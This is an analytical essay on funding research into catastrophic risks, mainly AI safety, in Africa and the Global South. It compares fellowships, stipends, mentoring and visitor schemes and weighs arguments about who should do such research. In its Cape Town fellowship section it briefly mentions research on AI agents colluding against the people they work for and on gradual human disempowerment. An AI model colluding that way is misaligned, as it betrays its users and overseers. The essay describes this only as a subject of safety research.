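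Futerman replied that the usual criteria may be poor at finding original ideas, and suggested a lottery among all proposals above a certain standard. He also believed that the DEGREES Initiative, which supports research in developing countries on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, had built the world's largest team on that subject for less than the budget of ERA, a fellowship programme in Cambridge. He gave no figures, and the size of a team doesn't show how good its research is. But if a year of research costs half as much in Nairobi as in Cambridge, a funder can take a chance on twice as many people.

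The commenter who raised the issue of merit accepted the point about cost but thought that applicants from rich countries could contribute sooner because they had more training. Fellowships for people with less training could still have a larger counterfactual effect, because more of the fellows could not otherwise have entered the field. A funder who expects a crisis within three years may reasonably prefer people who are ready now.

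AI poses a further problem because a few companies in the United States and China build the most advanced systems. A researcher in Accra can't inspect an unreleased model, and Ghana's parliament can't order a Californian company to stop training one. This is a strong objection to some projects, such as a Ghanaian institute that would monitor these companies' internal safety practices. It is a weaker objection to technical research on models that anyone can download, or to work on the levers that ILINA asks about. Those levers may turn out to be weak, and a funder should want evidence that at least one works before paying for a programme to use them. The objection hardly applies to pandemics or food shortages, since a dangerous pathogen can begin to spread in any country and every country has to feed its people.

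If money should go where the risk falls most, as some people think, that is a reason to fund research that benefits the most exposed countries. It is also a reason to fund researchers in those countries when they know something that outsiders don't, or when officials will trust their findings more. Catastrophes short of extinction would hit some places harder than others. For example, a poor country that imports most of its grain would suffer badly if exporters stopped selling. But a modelling group in another country might produce the best study of that danger, and the money might do more good if spent on storing grain. Extinction would affect everyone, so exposure to that risk is no reason to favour any region.

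Critics of Cremer and Kemp have also argued that you can't tell who benefits from an institute's work by looking at who it employs. Covid-19 pushed millions of people in poorer countries into extreme poverty, so a team of Americans who prevented the next pandemic would do more for Malawi than a few research posts there. The reply is that a grant to that team is only certain to pay salaries, while the benefits depend on whether the research works. Someone who doubts that it will work sees only money going to well-paid people in rich countries.

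The critics have the stronger argument, at least for a funder that already believes in the research. But staff lists can still show who was involved when an institute chose its questions. A team in which nobody has worked in a rural clinic may not think to ask how a vaccine would stay cold there. One adviser with the right experience could fix that and would cost much less than a new institute.

A more basic objection is that majorities have often been badly wrong, for example about slavery and the rights of women, so saying that few people hold a view is not much of a criticism of it. Cremer and Kemp concede that an unusual view may be correct, but they worry about relying on a single one when nobody can be sure. That worry is a reason to pay for some work by people who disagree with the funder, wherever they live.

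### Whether existential risk is a rich country's worry

Everyone in the debate so far agrees that existential risk deserves study, but they disagree about who should do it. Singh and Vale object to the agenda itself in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of the AI industry. They argue that talk of a future superintelligence distracts from harms that AI already causes in poorer countries, and that these harms are comparable in size and moral importance to those existential risk researchers predict.

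Their examples are military, economic and environmental. Armed forces, mostly from rich countries, have used partly autonomous weapons in the Middle East, North Africa and the Horn of Africa, and a UN panel reported their use against retreating forces in Libya. Chatbots threaten call-centre work in countries such as the Philippines. Mining materials for AI hardware and dumping the hardware after use pollute places with weak regulation.

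The harms are real, but the claim that they are comparable in size is hard to accept. For call centres, Singh and Vale cite a press report that companies used chatbots less than 10% of the time before the Covid-19 pandemic and almost 25% in 2021. Those figures don't show how many people lost their jobs. Even mass unemployment in the Philippines would not be a global catastrophe by any of the usual thresholds. Singh and Vale rely on a wider idea of existential risk, in which a society's exposure and vulnerability matter as much as the size of the hazard. That definition would make many ordinary disasters existential for somebody.

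They argue more persuasively that agendas set largely in rich countries determine which problems get the limited money for research. Whether research on existential risk takes money from research on present harms depends on where the money comes from. If Coefficient Giving pays for a fellowship in Nairobi from its budget for catastrophic risks, the money would probably otherwise have gone to a fellowship in Berkeley, and Kenya's poor lose nothing. If IDRC paid for the same fellowship, the money could otherwise have gone to a study of jobs or health. A new programme can also do harm without taking money from other research, by hiring the one epidemiologist a local hospital was relying on.

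The CSER signatories say that work on longer-term threats must not mean neglecting immediate social problems. That principle is sensible, but it is no guide to dividing a budget. Some subjects fit both agendas. For example, a researcher in Tripoli who studies autonomous weapons would be working on a present harm and on a possible route to a much larger one. Most subjects don't fit both so easily. A funder should state in its call which risks it will pay for, because an applicant who wants to study e-waste will otherwise have to present it as a threat to civilisation.

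### Choosing an instrument

A grant can serve two purposes, but the funder should decide in advance which matters more. Suppose a funder hires a negotiator who persuades a ministry to plan for a food crisis but writes no papers. The grant has succeeded if the funder wanted influence, but a funder that wanted research should have hired someone else. The table matches each purpose to the grants most likely to serve it.

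| Main purpose | Whom to look for | Instrument to try first | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find overlooked talent | Able newcomers with few other ways into the field | A fellowship with an open call, then a visit or a post in any country | Former fellows do good research that they probably wouldn't have done otherwise |
| Use local knowledge | Specialists who already work on the problem in the region | A project grant or university partnership | Researchers elsewhere change a model or a plan because of the findings |
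| Make judgements more representative | People who would bear the risk, and scholars who dispute the field's assumptions | Surveys, citizens' assemblies, and posts whose holders choose their own topics | An institute or funder changes a decision after hearing from them |
| Reach governments | People whom officials already trust | A post of several years in the country's capital | Officials come back for more advice and act on some of it |

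## Funding fellowships and posts in the researcher's own region

A fellowship in Nairobi or Cape Town lets someone start working on catastrophic risks without first moving to England or California. ILINA, in Nairobi, trains people from Africa part-time and now mostly online, while the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship brought an international group to Cape Town for three months of full-time research.

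### ILINA in Nairobi

ILINA began as the project of one person, Cecil Abungu. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended $294,000 for him to organise a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism for recent graduates and advanced undergraduates in English-speaking Africa. Abungu lectures at Strathmore Law School in Nairobi and is a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to CSER's *Cecil Abungu*. The two affiliations probably helped, since he could recruit students in Nairobi and ask for advice in Cambridge.

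In its third year, the ILINA Program offered a 12-week seminar from June to August, which undergraduates could join in person in Nairobi or online from elsewhere in Africa (ILINA Program, 2024). Recent graduates could apply for fellowships. Fellows attended the same seminar, then worked at least 20 hours a week from September to November on their own project, with a mentor. Each fellow received $3,500. The subjects were AI, pandemics and other biological risks, and animal welfare, which isn't a catastrophic risk but interests many of the same donors.

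Starting a fellowship with a seminar lets fellows learn about the field before they choose a research question. ILINA picked its 2024 fellows before its 12-week seminar began, so it couldn't use the seminar to decide whom to select. A funder could instead admit thirty people to a seminar, which costs little to run online, and then offer paid projects to the best eight.

The format has since changed slightly. *Junior Research Fellowship*, an AI-written entry on an effective altruism opportunities board, describes the 2026 version as remote, with occasional in-person meetings. The fellowship has governance and technical tracks, runs a seminar from April to June and a project from August to November, and pays $5,000.

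The governance fellows could choose from seven areas in ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, all about AI. Some require knowledge of the region, such as how African countries that borrow from the EU's AI law should adapt it. Others could be studied just as easily outside Africa, such as how to legally protect whistleblowers who report a danger that experts still dispute. So ILINA seems to want both local knowledge and overlooked talent.

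ILINA has also asked donors on Manifund to fund a $12,000 stipend for each fellow, in line with other fellowships on existential risk from AI, and travel to conferences. The appeal was still $79,950 short of its goal, enough for six such stipends and some travel. People who knew Abungu's work left friendly comments, and one wrote that he was betting on the founder. Abungu had to ask in the comments how to get the money to his fiscal sponsor, BERI, because he hadn't done it before.

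The ILINA Program reported in 2024 that former participants had gone on to the research fellowship at GovAI, a British institute for AI governance, to the AI Futures Fellowship and to a training programme at Animal Advocacy Africa. The GovAI places are the best evidence of quality, because an outside institute chose these people from many applicants. Abungu advises the AI Futures Fellowship, so a place there is weaker evidence that outsiders rate ILINA's fellows highly. ILINA gave no numbers, so the share of participants who went on to these programmes is unknown.

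ILINA also has research posts more senior than its fellowship. Grace Chege, one of its junior research scholars, spoke for Africa in a Brookings (2025) webinar on AI safety and the "global majority". Another, Gathoni Ireri, studies how policy could reduce manipulation by AI systems and is a research assistant at the University of Cape Town, according to Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri*.

### The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town

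AI Safety South Africa, a small organisation in Cape Town, ran this fellowship from January to April 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation set the research direction, recruited mentors and provided much of the money. The University of Cape Town's AI Initiative gave institutional support, and PIBBSS, which has run similar fellowships since 2022, helped with operations. Cooperative AI is the study of how AI systems can work well with people and with one another. It also covers dangers such as AI agents colluding against the people they work for. Fellows could also study "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose control of society bit by bit as AI systems take over their roles.

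More than 1,000 people applied, according to the organisers' appeal on Manifund. The organisers wanted 12 to 15 fellows at about $20,500 each, but $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation covered only six. They considered the small cohort their most urgent risk, because fellows learn from one another and six people make a poor network. Meanwhile, UCT AI Initiative's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) was inviting applicants to join a group of 12. Recruiting while still raising money is common, but it is hard on applicants, who can't tell that half the places may not exist. A funder could avoid this by committing the money before the call opens.

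The fellowship ended with ten fellows. At $20,500 each, they would have cost $205,000, which is $75,000 more than the organisers had when they wrote the appeal. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* also thanks the Survival and Flourishing Fund for funding and the company Lambda for computing time.

The ten fellows came from South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, the United States and Switzerland. The foundation does not say how many came from each country, but at most four can have been African, because each of the six countries outside Africa supplied at least one. *Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, another AI-written listing, promised that at least 30% of fellows would be from South Africa. If the organisers kept that promise, three fellows were South African and one was Sudanese; otherwise, as few as two fellows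 could have been African.

Each fellow made a poster about their research, and some presented their work at a closing event with more than 80 guests. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low built Habermolt, a tool for testing whether AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf represent them faithfully. Omer Abead made a benchmark for testing whether agents can tell when it is appropriate to share private information with other agents. Akash Kundu worked on a game theory problem about when agents cooperate because they resemble each other.

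That is a respectable output for three months. Leo Hyams, who runs AI Safety South Africa, calls the programme a great success, but he is hardly neutral, and we can't tell from the posters what the fellows would have done otherwise. The programme accepted about one applicant in a hundred, from a pool that included people from Oxford and Stanford, so some of the ten fellows could probably have won a place elsewhere. If an organiser selects the applicants with the strongest records, the posters will be good, but the programme may add little to what the fellows would have done anyway.

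### What $20,500 pays for

The first column of figures in the table shows the organisers' percentages applied to the cost of one fellow. The other columns are illustrative and assume that costs paid monthly total four times as much over a year, that the programme pays for travel, the retreat and souvenirs only once, and that the sponsor's fee and the buffer stay the same share of the total.

| Item | Share | Visitor, 3 months | Resident, 3 months | Visitor, 1 year | Resident, 1 year |
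|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 | $9,430 | $37,720 | $37,720 |
| Accommodation | 10% | $2,050 | – | $8,200 | – |
| Research managers | 9% | $1,845 | $1,845 | $7,380 | $7,380 |
| Travel | 5% | $1,025 | – | $1,025 | – |
| Compute | 2% | $410 | $410 | $1,640 | $1,640 |
| Meals, office, overhead | 10% | $2,050 | $2,050 | $8,200 | $8,200 |
| Retreat, souvenirs | 4% | $820 | $820 | $820 | $820 |
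| Fiscal sponsorship | 8% | $1,640 | $1,354 | $6,045 | $5,187 |
| Buffer | 6% | $1,230 | $1,015 | $4,534 | $3,890 |
| **Total** | 100% | **$20,500** | **$16,924** | **$75,564** | **$64,837** |

A fellow who already lives in Cape Town saves the programme about $3,600, so the money for ten visitors would pay for twelve residents. This comparison is slightly unfair to the residents, because they pay rent out of their stipends while the visitors live free. If the programme gave residents the same housing money, it would save only about $1,200 each. However, the organisers' average of $1,025 is low for a return flight from China or the United States. It may include some local fellows, in which case a visitor costs more than the table shows.

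The fiscal sponsor's fee is larger than the travel budget. For ten fellows it comes to $16,400, nearly the cost of an extra resident.

Only $410 per fellow goes to compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that run AI models. That may be enough to test existing models or do theory, but not to train a sizeable model. A nine-week fellowship in Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers each fellow up to $10,000 of compute, according to AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026*. Lambda's donation may have closed some of the gap, but a funder who wants technical research should ask about compute first, because a 2% share suits fields that need little compute, such as law and philosophy.

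A year-long fellowship costs a little less than four times as much as a three-month one, since each fellow still flies in only once. But few employers would provide free dinners and a flat for a year. A more realistic post would pay a resident, say, $2,000 a month with neither, and would cost around $45,000 on the same assumptions. Employment adds costs that a stipend avoids, such as pension contributions and sick leave, so a careful budget would be somewhat higher.

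### Who can apply

ILINA's 2024 call was for people from Africa. The Cape Town fellowship was open to everyone, with a minimum share of places for South Africans. Its organisers hoped to give African researchers a way into the field, help researchers from elsewhere who struggle to get visas for Britain or the United States, and make Cape Town a centre for AI safety.

An open call brings in more experienced fellows, from whom the local ones can learn, and makes it easier to attract well-known mentors. It also makes newcomers from the region compete with people who have had much better chances to build a record. A quota protects some of these newcomers, but a quota for one country doesn't help applicants from neighbouring countries, and South Africa is one of the richest countries on the continent. If the purpose is to find overlooked talent in Africa, reserving half the places for Africans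 from any country would make more sense than reserving 30% for South Africans.

Some funders require applicants to already hold an academic post. The three-year Iso Lomso fellowship at the Stellenbosch Institute for Advanced Study (STIAS) is open to scholars in any discipline who have a post in Africa and finished a doctorate within the past seven years. STIAS's *10th Iso Lomso cohort announced* (2026) reports more than 140 applications in the latest round. Requiring a post means that every fellow has a job to return to. In catastrophic-risk research, the same requirement would exclude nearly all newcomers because hardly any African university has posts in the subject, though an agronomist or virologist with a post in a neighbouring field would qualify.

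Some fellowships also need people with more experience than a recent graduate has. Brown University Pandemic Center's *Fellowship Announcement* asks applicants for a graduate degree and at least five years of further training or work, because the fellows will help write biosecurity policies for Africa inside bodies such as the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC).

Eligibility rules that are too narrow can shrink the pool of applicants or exclude good people over paperwork. If the rules are too loose, a programme set up for Africa can end up with mostly fellows from elsewhere who would otherwise have gone to London. Organisers should publish applications and offers by country. The figures for the Cape Town fellowship, which had a thousand applicants, would be especially interesting.

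### How long it lasts

A three-month fellowship is long enough to find out whether someone likes research and is good at it, but it leaves little time for the research itself, since a fellow may spend the first month choosing a question and the last one applying for the next position. It also suits students better than people with jobs, who would have to resign or get leave. ILINA's fellowship avoids that problem by taking 20 hours a week, but a fellow who does AI policy research on top of a full-time job as a lawyer will get tired after a few months.

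Posts of two or three years are easier to find in other fields. The Future Africa Research Leadership Fellowship, at the University of Pretoria, lasts two years. Future Africa's *Build your networks* (2026) reports that the programme chose 22 fellows from ten African countries out of 500 applicants. Iso Lomso fellows arrive with a doctorate and an academic post, so a funder can commit three years to them with some confidence. Few graduates new to catastrophic risks can offer as much evidence of what they will do.

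For $205,000, a funder can buy ten Cape Town fellowships or four of the $45,000 posts. If nobody yet knows which researchers are good, the fellowships are the better purchase, because three or four of the fellows will probably deserve much more support than the rest. Once the funder has identified those fellows, giving them another three-month fellowship wastes their time. A programme is too short if its fellows leave with drafts that never become papers, or if the same people move from one fellowship to another. If a fellow has clearly lost interest by the sixth month and the contract runs for another eighteen, the programme is too long.

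### What it pays

The table compares stipends per hour of work, counting full-time as 40 hours a week. ILINA's true rates are lower than shown because the table uses its minimum hours and excludes time spent in its seminar. The stipend from the International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (ICGEB) is converted from rand at approximate recent exchange rates.

| Fellowship | Place | Stipend | Approximate hours | Per hour | Housing on top |
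|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICGEB biosecurity, two months | Cape Town | about $2,000 | 350 | $6 | none advertised |
| ILINA, 2024 | Nairobi or online | $3,500 | 250 | $14 | none advertised |
| ILINA, 2026 | online | $5,000 | 350 | $14 | none advertised |
| Cooperative AI | Cape Town | $9,000 | 520 | $17 | yes |
| CBAI | Cambridge, Massachusetts | $10,000 | 360 | $28 | yes |
| ILINA, as sought on Manifund | online | $12,000 | 350 | $34 | none advertised |

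ILINA's increase from $3,500 to $5,000 came with a project period about a month longer, so the hourly rate hardly changed. The $12,000 it sought would put its hourly rate above CBAI's if the workload stayed the same. Including the hours spent in ILINA's seminar and the cost of CBAI's free housing would probably put ILINA's rate below CBAI's.

ICGEB sets its stipends by city. According to Opportunities for Africans, a biosecurity fellow receives €1,500 a month in Trieste, $1,122 in New Delhi and 16,500 rand in Cape Town. The Cooperative AI fellows in Cape Town received about three times as much as ICGEB's fellows there. Both amounts can be justified, because ICGEB's fellows visit a laboratory to learn a technique, and some may still draw a salary at home, while AI Safety South Africa was competing for people with offers from London and Berkeley.

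The argument for international pay is that the work is the same and the best candidates have other options. A Kenyan programmer who can do good research on AI can also work remotely for a foreign company, and she won't turn that work down for a stipend that is decent for Nairobi. Low pay, like unpaid entry work, also favours people with savings or family money.

But higher stipends mean fewer fellows. The Cape Town budget would have paid for two more at $2,000 a month instead of $3,000. High pay can also draw staff away from local universities and hospitals. When the fellowship ends, someone who has earned $3,000 a month may find that every research job in the country pays half that, and may leave to keep the same income. So a fellowship meant to strengthen a country can cause brain drain even if it doesn't fund travel abroad.

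The Future of Life Institute's Vitalik Buterin fellowships supported doctoral students and postdocs working on existential risk from AI and reportedly adjusted their stipends to local conditions. This is a sensible compromise, but "local conditions" could mean rents and food prices, or what other doctoral students in the city receive. These would give quite different stipends in an expensive city with badly paid students, such as Lagos, so a funder should say which it means.

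International pay rates seem right for three months' work, because the disruption is brief and a good candidate may need persuading. For a post of a year or more, a better guide is what a good local employer pays somebody of the same age and skill, plus a margin for the risk of taking a temporary job. Some part-time posts don't need a high rate either. Carleton University's *Call for research fellows* offers $11,000, a little over $900 a month, for a part-time year studying how communities govern border areas in Africa. It is aimed at people already immersed in the subject.

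Stipends are too low if candidates turn down offers, or accept them and quietly keep a second job. Very high stipends attract applicants who can't explain why they want to study the subject. Organisers should ask everyone who declines an offer what they did instead and what it paid.

### Mentors

The eight mentors whom the Cooperative AI Foundation names work at Google DeepMind, at the foundation itself and at universities or institutes in North America, Germany and Singapore. None is at an African institution, which is unsurprising because the field has so few senior people in Africa. A good mentor abroad is better than a weak one nearby, but time differences can delay help. Seattle is nine or ten hours behind Cape Town, so a fellow who gets stuck in the morning may wait until evening for an answer.

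The programme dealt with this by hiring research managers to keep projects moving, comment on drafts and advise fellows on careers, which didn't require expertise in each project. One of them, Claude Formanek, was a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town with publications at major machine-learning conferences. Research managers accounted for 9% of the budget, and a programme with distant mentors should probably not spend less. The budget has no line for the mentors, who presumably volunteered or were paid by their employers. That works for three months, but over a year an unpaid mentor at a busy laboratory is likely to start cancelling calls.

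The fellowship also put its fellows in touch with nearby researchers. In March, AI Safety South Africa and the Policy Innovation Lab held a workshop at Stellenbosch University where local researchers shared their work on AI safety and governance. A one-day workshop like this costs little, and for a fellow who stays in the country it may be more useful than a monthly call with a professor in Boston.

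Some programmes expect applicants to find their own mentor. ICGEB, for example, asks for a written statement from one of its group leaders with each application. This ensures that someone is expecting the fellow, but it favours people who already know whom to write to and how. A programme that helps applicants find a mentor during its interviews, as PIBBSS does, is fairer to outsiders.

When mentoring goes wrong, fellows' projects often look like small pieces of the mentor's own research, and the fellows can't say why their questions matter. A simple check is to ask fellows, after they have left, how many hours they spent with their mentor and whether the mentor would write them a reference.

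### The host organisation

ILINA and AI Safety South Africa are small organisations set up to do this kind of work. They can move fast and everyone in them cares about the subject, but they depend heavily on a few people and a few grants. Similar groups elsewhere include WhiteBox Research in Manila and AI Safety Argentina. Groups this small can change a great deal in a year, so a funder should ask for the dates and size of a group's latest cohort before using the group as a model.

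The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, runs a biosecurity fellowship that needs no special host because fellows stay with their current employer. According to the AI-written listing *Fellowship, Biosecurity, Global South Fellowship Programme*, applicants must be from an eligible country and based in one, and their employer must agree. For up to a year from January 2026, fellows work remotely with CEPI's teams and travel for at most 10% of their time, and CEPI reimburses their salary. Fellows don't need a visa for the post itself, and the arrangement avoids the stipend problem because they earn the same as before.

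CEPI ran a similar but wider fellowship for the Global South, whose second cohort began in mid-2025. CEPI's *Dr Umar Ahmad* interviews one fellow, a genomics scientist in Nigeria who kept his posts at Sa'adu Zungur University and Africa CDC. His project was a plan to sustain CEPI's laboratory networks in the long term, based on interviews with the laboratories and others. CEPI's *Dr Navneet Bichha* introduces another fellow, a physician from Nepal who joined the epidemiology and data science department.

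Ahmad says he learned how a large vaccine organisation works and hopes the fellowship will bring his institutions closer to it. CEPI got advice from someone who knows how laboratories manage when supplies run short. It is less clear whether his university gained much, since it had to share him. A fellow with three roles can easily end up doing the new one in the evenings. The Brown fellowship limits this by capping the work at half of a fellow's time, and fellows negotiate that time with their employers (Brown University Pandemic Center, 2024).

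CEPI's model suits experienced people in fields where poorer countries already have employers, such as public health. It would not help a graduate without a job, or support research on AI risk in a country where no institution does any. An employer can also refuse to release the fellow, or sign the letter and still expect them to do their usual work. A funder can pay the employer for a replacement, and should ask the fellow privately halfway through the year who is doing their usual work.

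### After the fellowship

Three months of training has little value if the fellow's next job is in another field. The organisers in Cape Town expected local universities to want more AI safety researchers, and the fellowship listing mentioned possible posts at the University of Cape Town's African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. The hub's *About the Hub* lists 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student, so most of its places are for students, and a fellow who already has a doctorate may find no post there.

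PIBBSS is bringing about 20 fellows to Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, with the same $3,000 a month and free accommodation. It invites doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from all countries and does not advertise a minimum share of places for Africans. The fellows will help to make the city a centre for the field, but many of them could be visitors who leave when the programme ends.

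An earlier training programme, Condor Camp South Africa, introduced 24 people to AI safety in November 2024. Its organisers reported on Manifund that a third of them, or about eight, then applied for entry-level positions such as Anthropic's fellowship. All eight or so passed the first screening, and about two reached the later stages. Six participants started the first AI safety groups at two South African universities, which may matter more in the long run. Nobody compared the participants with similar students who hadn't attended, and people who sign up for such a camp are more likely to apply for these jobs anyway.

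The Future of Life Institute has supported doctoral students and postdocs since 2021, but it is taking no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme. The institute's *Fellowships* gives no date for a return. A regional programme that had counted on this support as the next step for fellows who want a doctorate would now have to find an alternative.

Holding back some money from the start is safer. With $205,000, a programme on the Cape Town model could take eight fellows instead of ten and keep $41,000. At the monthly cost of a resident on the full stipend, that would pay for the best fellow to stay another seven months, long enough to turn a poster into a paper and apply for a longer post nearby.

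## Paying for visits to established centres

The Cooperative AI fellows in Cape Town had mentors on other continents. A visitor subsidy pays for a researcher to visit people like those mentors. It costs much less than funding a post, and the researcher can keep a job at home. But the researcher needs a visa, and the United States refuses more than half of the visitor-visa applications it gets from Kenyans and Nigerians.

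### What a visit adds

A researcher in Accra can join an established centre's seminars by video, read the forums and send a mentor her drafts. But unless she visits, she probably won't see the centre's own drafts, and nobody will introduce her to a colleague over lunch. Someone who has worked beside her for two months can also write a more convincing reference than someone who has met her on ten calls.

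Former fellows of ERA, the Existential Risk Alliance in Cambridge, mention similar benefits. In Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023), one says the fellowship gave her "the time and legitimacy to speak to experts". Another was surprised by how willing senior researchers were to advise him and introduce him to others. These are testimonials from satisfied fellows who had both studied at universities in rich countries. Someone with fewer contacts might gain more from the same eight weeks, or might find the experts harder to approach.

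A visit also frees an academic from teaching, but paid leave at home would do that for less money. Funders can ask applicants what they would do at the centre that they couldn't do with the same sum in their own city. "Learn to run this group's crop model from the two people who built it" is a better answer than "work on my book".

### From invitation to return

The Centre for Research in the Arts, Humanities and Social Sciences (CRASSH) brings up to three scholars a year from the Global South to Cambridge for one term. Its *Global South Fellowships* sets out the conditions for 2025.

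| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 February 2024 | Applications close |
| End of March 2024 | CRASSH announces the results |
| Mid-August 2024 | Fellows confirm travel dates, five months before arrival |
| Mid-September 2024 | Latest date to apply for a visa, four months before the start |
| Mid-January 2025 | Fellows arrive and move into college rooms |
| Mid-March 2025 | Term ends, and nine months of online access begin |

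Nearly eleven months pass between the deadline and arrival. Researchers need that time to arrange leave, and CRASSH requires a letter from the head of department agreeing to the leave. They also have to settle family plans early, because CRASSH can name dependants in its letter of invitation only if it knows about them before the letter is sent.

Programmes find the named collaborator in different ways. The University of Birmingham's *Global South Fellowship Program* tells applicants to search staff directories and write to possible hosts. Under the Australian National University's *CASS Global South Visiting Fellowship Program*, an ANU academic nominates the visitor. ERA accepts its fellows first and then matches them with mentors. This suits outsiders, but a host who has chosen a visitor probably has more reason to make time for them. A programme could get some of both benefits by shortlisting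 applicants itself and letting hosts choose from the list.

Plans for what happens after a visit tend to be vague. CRASSH hopes that visits will lead to collaboration, but its application questions cover only the visit. A funder could ask the visitor and host to agree on one joint piece of work and a deadline for it, and set aside about £1,000 for them to meet again.

### Schemes for visitors from the Global South

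CSER, the obvious host in Cambridge, does not appear to have run a visitor subsidy for researchers from the Global South. Its *Careers* page lists no vacancies and invites researchers to send a CV, but offers visitors no money. CSaP's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, a list of members on another Cambridge centre's site, includes a visiting researcher and a CRASSH visiting fellow, but doesn't show who paid for them. It is unclear whether Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, now closed, or its Global Priorities Institute ever subsidised such visits. The comparisons therefore have to come from general university schemes.

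| | CRASSH | Birmingham and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Scholars with at least a half-time post in the Global South and a doctorate at least five years old | Early-career researchers with a doctorate, from universities in the Global South |
| Length | Just over eight weeks | Up to three months |
| Travel | Economy return fare and visa | Up to £850 |
| Housing | Free college room | Paid from the stipend |
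| Living costs | Up to £140 a week, against receipts | £1,500 a month |

Both schemes require a doctorate, so the mathematics graduate in Lagos would not qualify for either. The agronomist in Malawi might get into the Birmingham scheme, which favours global health, sustainability and access to education but allows some flexibility.

CRASSH changes its theme and its partner department each year. The 2025 theme was religious boundaries. The 2026 theme, science, politics and justice, included disarmament and the moral responsibility of scientific experts, according to Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *CRASSH*. A historian of nuclear weapons in Brazil could have applied in that round but would have struggled to fit the theme a year earlier. A funder could offer to pay for a year with CSER as the partner. That would bring three scholars to Cambridge through a scheme that already has rooms,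 rules and an administrator, and would be a cheap way to find out whether such visits are worth repeating.

Oxford's AfOx fellowship gives African researchers a year-long affiliation, with ten months online and two in Oxford, in May and June (Afroscientric, *AfOx Visiting Fellowship Programme*). One of the partners is Oxford's Pandemic Sciences Institute, which makes AfOx the closest of these schemes to catastrophic-risk research. Applicants must name an Oxford researcher as their collaborator, so they need a contact there before they apply.

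### The price of three months

For a three-month visit, Birmingham pays a £4,500 stipend and up to £850 for travel, or £5,350 at most. If a room costs £800 a month, the visitor has £2,100 of the stipend left for everything else, or about £160 a week. CRASSH's fellows get free housing and slightly less than £160 a week, because CRASSH expects them to pay most everyday costs from their salaries. A salary from a Nigerian university may not cover much of those costs in Cambridge.

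The published terms leave out several costs, which the next table estimates for a lecturer with a child. All the figures except the first two are illustrative.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Stipend, three months | £4,500 |
| Travel | £850 |
| Visa fee and trip to the visa centre | £200 |
| Insurance | £150 |
| Replacement teaching at home | £1,800 |
| Extra childcare at home | £900 |
| A second meeting with the host | £1,000 |
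| **Total** | **£9,400** |

On these assumptions, the full cost is about 75% more than the scheme pays, and someone else has to pay the difference. Colleagues may cover the teaching unpaid, which makes the next request for leave harder. The table also excludes the cost of the host's time, and a busy host may give very little time.

Bringing the family would cost far more than childcare at home. CRASSH doesn't pay for dependants and can't book housing for fellows with children, though it will contribute what a single room would have cost. A parent of small children may decide not to apply, and the organisers wouldn't know about it. An optional family allowance of £2,000 seems reasonable, and many visitors wouldn't need it.

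### Programmes open to everyone

Catastrophic-risk organisations have paid for visits through programmes that take people from any country. The best documented programme, ERA, brought 31 fellows, chosen from more than 600 applicants, to Cambridge for eight weeks in the summer of 2023. They worked on AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and extreme climate change, with help from seven research managers.

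Open Philanthropy gave ERA £661,720. If the whole grant went on the 2023 cohort, it came to about £21,000 per fellow, but it may have covered other things. Even half that amount per fellow would be a lot for eight weeks compared with the $20,500 that organisers in Cape Town budgeted for three months.

Trinity College's article says the 2023 fellows came from the United States, France, the Netherlands, Dubai, Israel, South Africa, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. Of these, only South Africa is clearly in the Global South. ERA has since narrowed its subject to AI. Its published biographies for three later cohorts give employers and universities but not nationalities, so the table counts fellows whose current institution is in the Global South.

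| Cohort | Fellows | Current institution in the Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 26 | None |
| Winter 2026 | 26 | None, unless Singapore counts |
| Summer 2026 | 24 | Two, in India and Iran |

ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes an engineer at the Indian company Sarvam AI and a student at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. A count by nationality would probably add an Indian lawyer on the same list who had recently studied at Cambridge. The borderline case in *Our Winter 2026 Fellows* is a former adviser to Malaysia's economy minister who now has a fellowship at a Singapore institute. Nearly all the people in *Our Fellows*, the summer 2025 list, are at American, British or other European institutions. Two out of 76 is a small share for a programme open to anyone over 18.

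The reason isn't clear from the lists. Perhaps few people from poorer countries apply, or those who apply do worse in the essays and interviews, or they win places but can't get visas. ERA needs better advertising if few apply, but an immigration lawyer if visas are the obstacle.

ERA's terms have also changed in a way that may matter to visitors from far away. Opportunity Desk (2025) advertised the winter 2026 fellowship with free accommodation and pay equivalent to £34,125 a year, or about £5,250 for eight weeks. For winter 2027, ERA's *About the Fellowship* lists £10,000 for ten weeks, visa support, travel and some meals, but not accommodation. The extra £340 or so a week may well cover a room, but a fellow in Dhaka would have to find a ten-week let in Cambridge from abroad, and perhaps pay the deposit before the first stipend arrives. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) ran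 a similar summer programme in Geneva in 2023 that included free accommodation on top of a $5,500 stipend.

Impact Academy's Global AI Safety Fellowship places people at leading organisations for three to six months. *Launching applications for the Global AI Safety Fellowship* names four of the partners: the Center for Human-Compatible AI and FAR.AI in Berkeley, and Conjecture and the UK's AI Security Institute in London. Impact Academy also offered $2,000 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. This is a sensible way to reach beyond the organisers' own contacts, although people tend to refer others like themselves.

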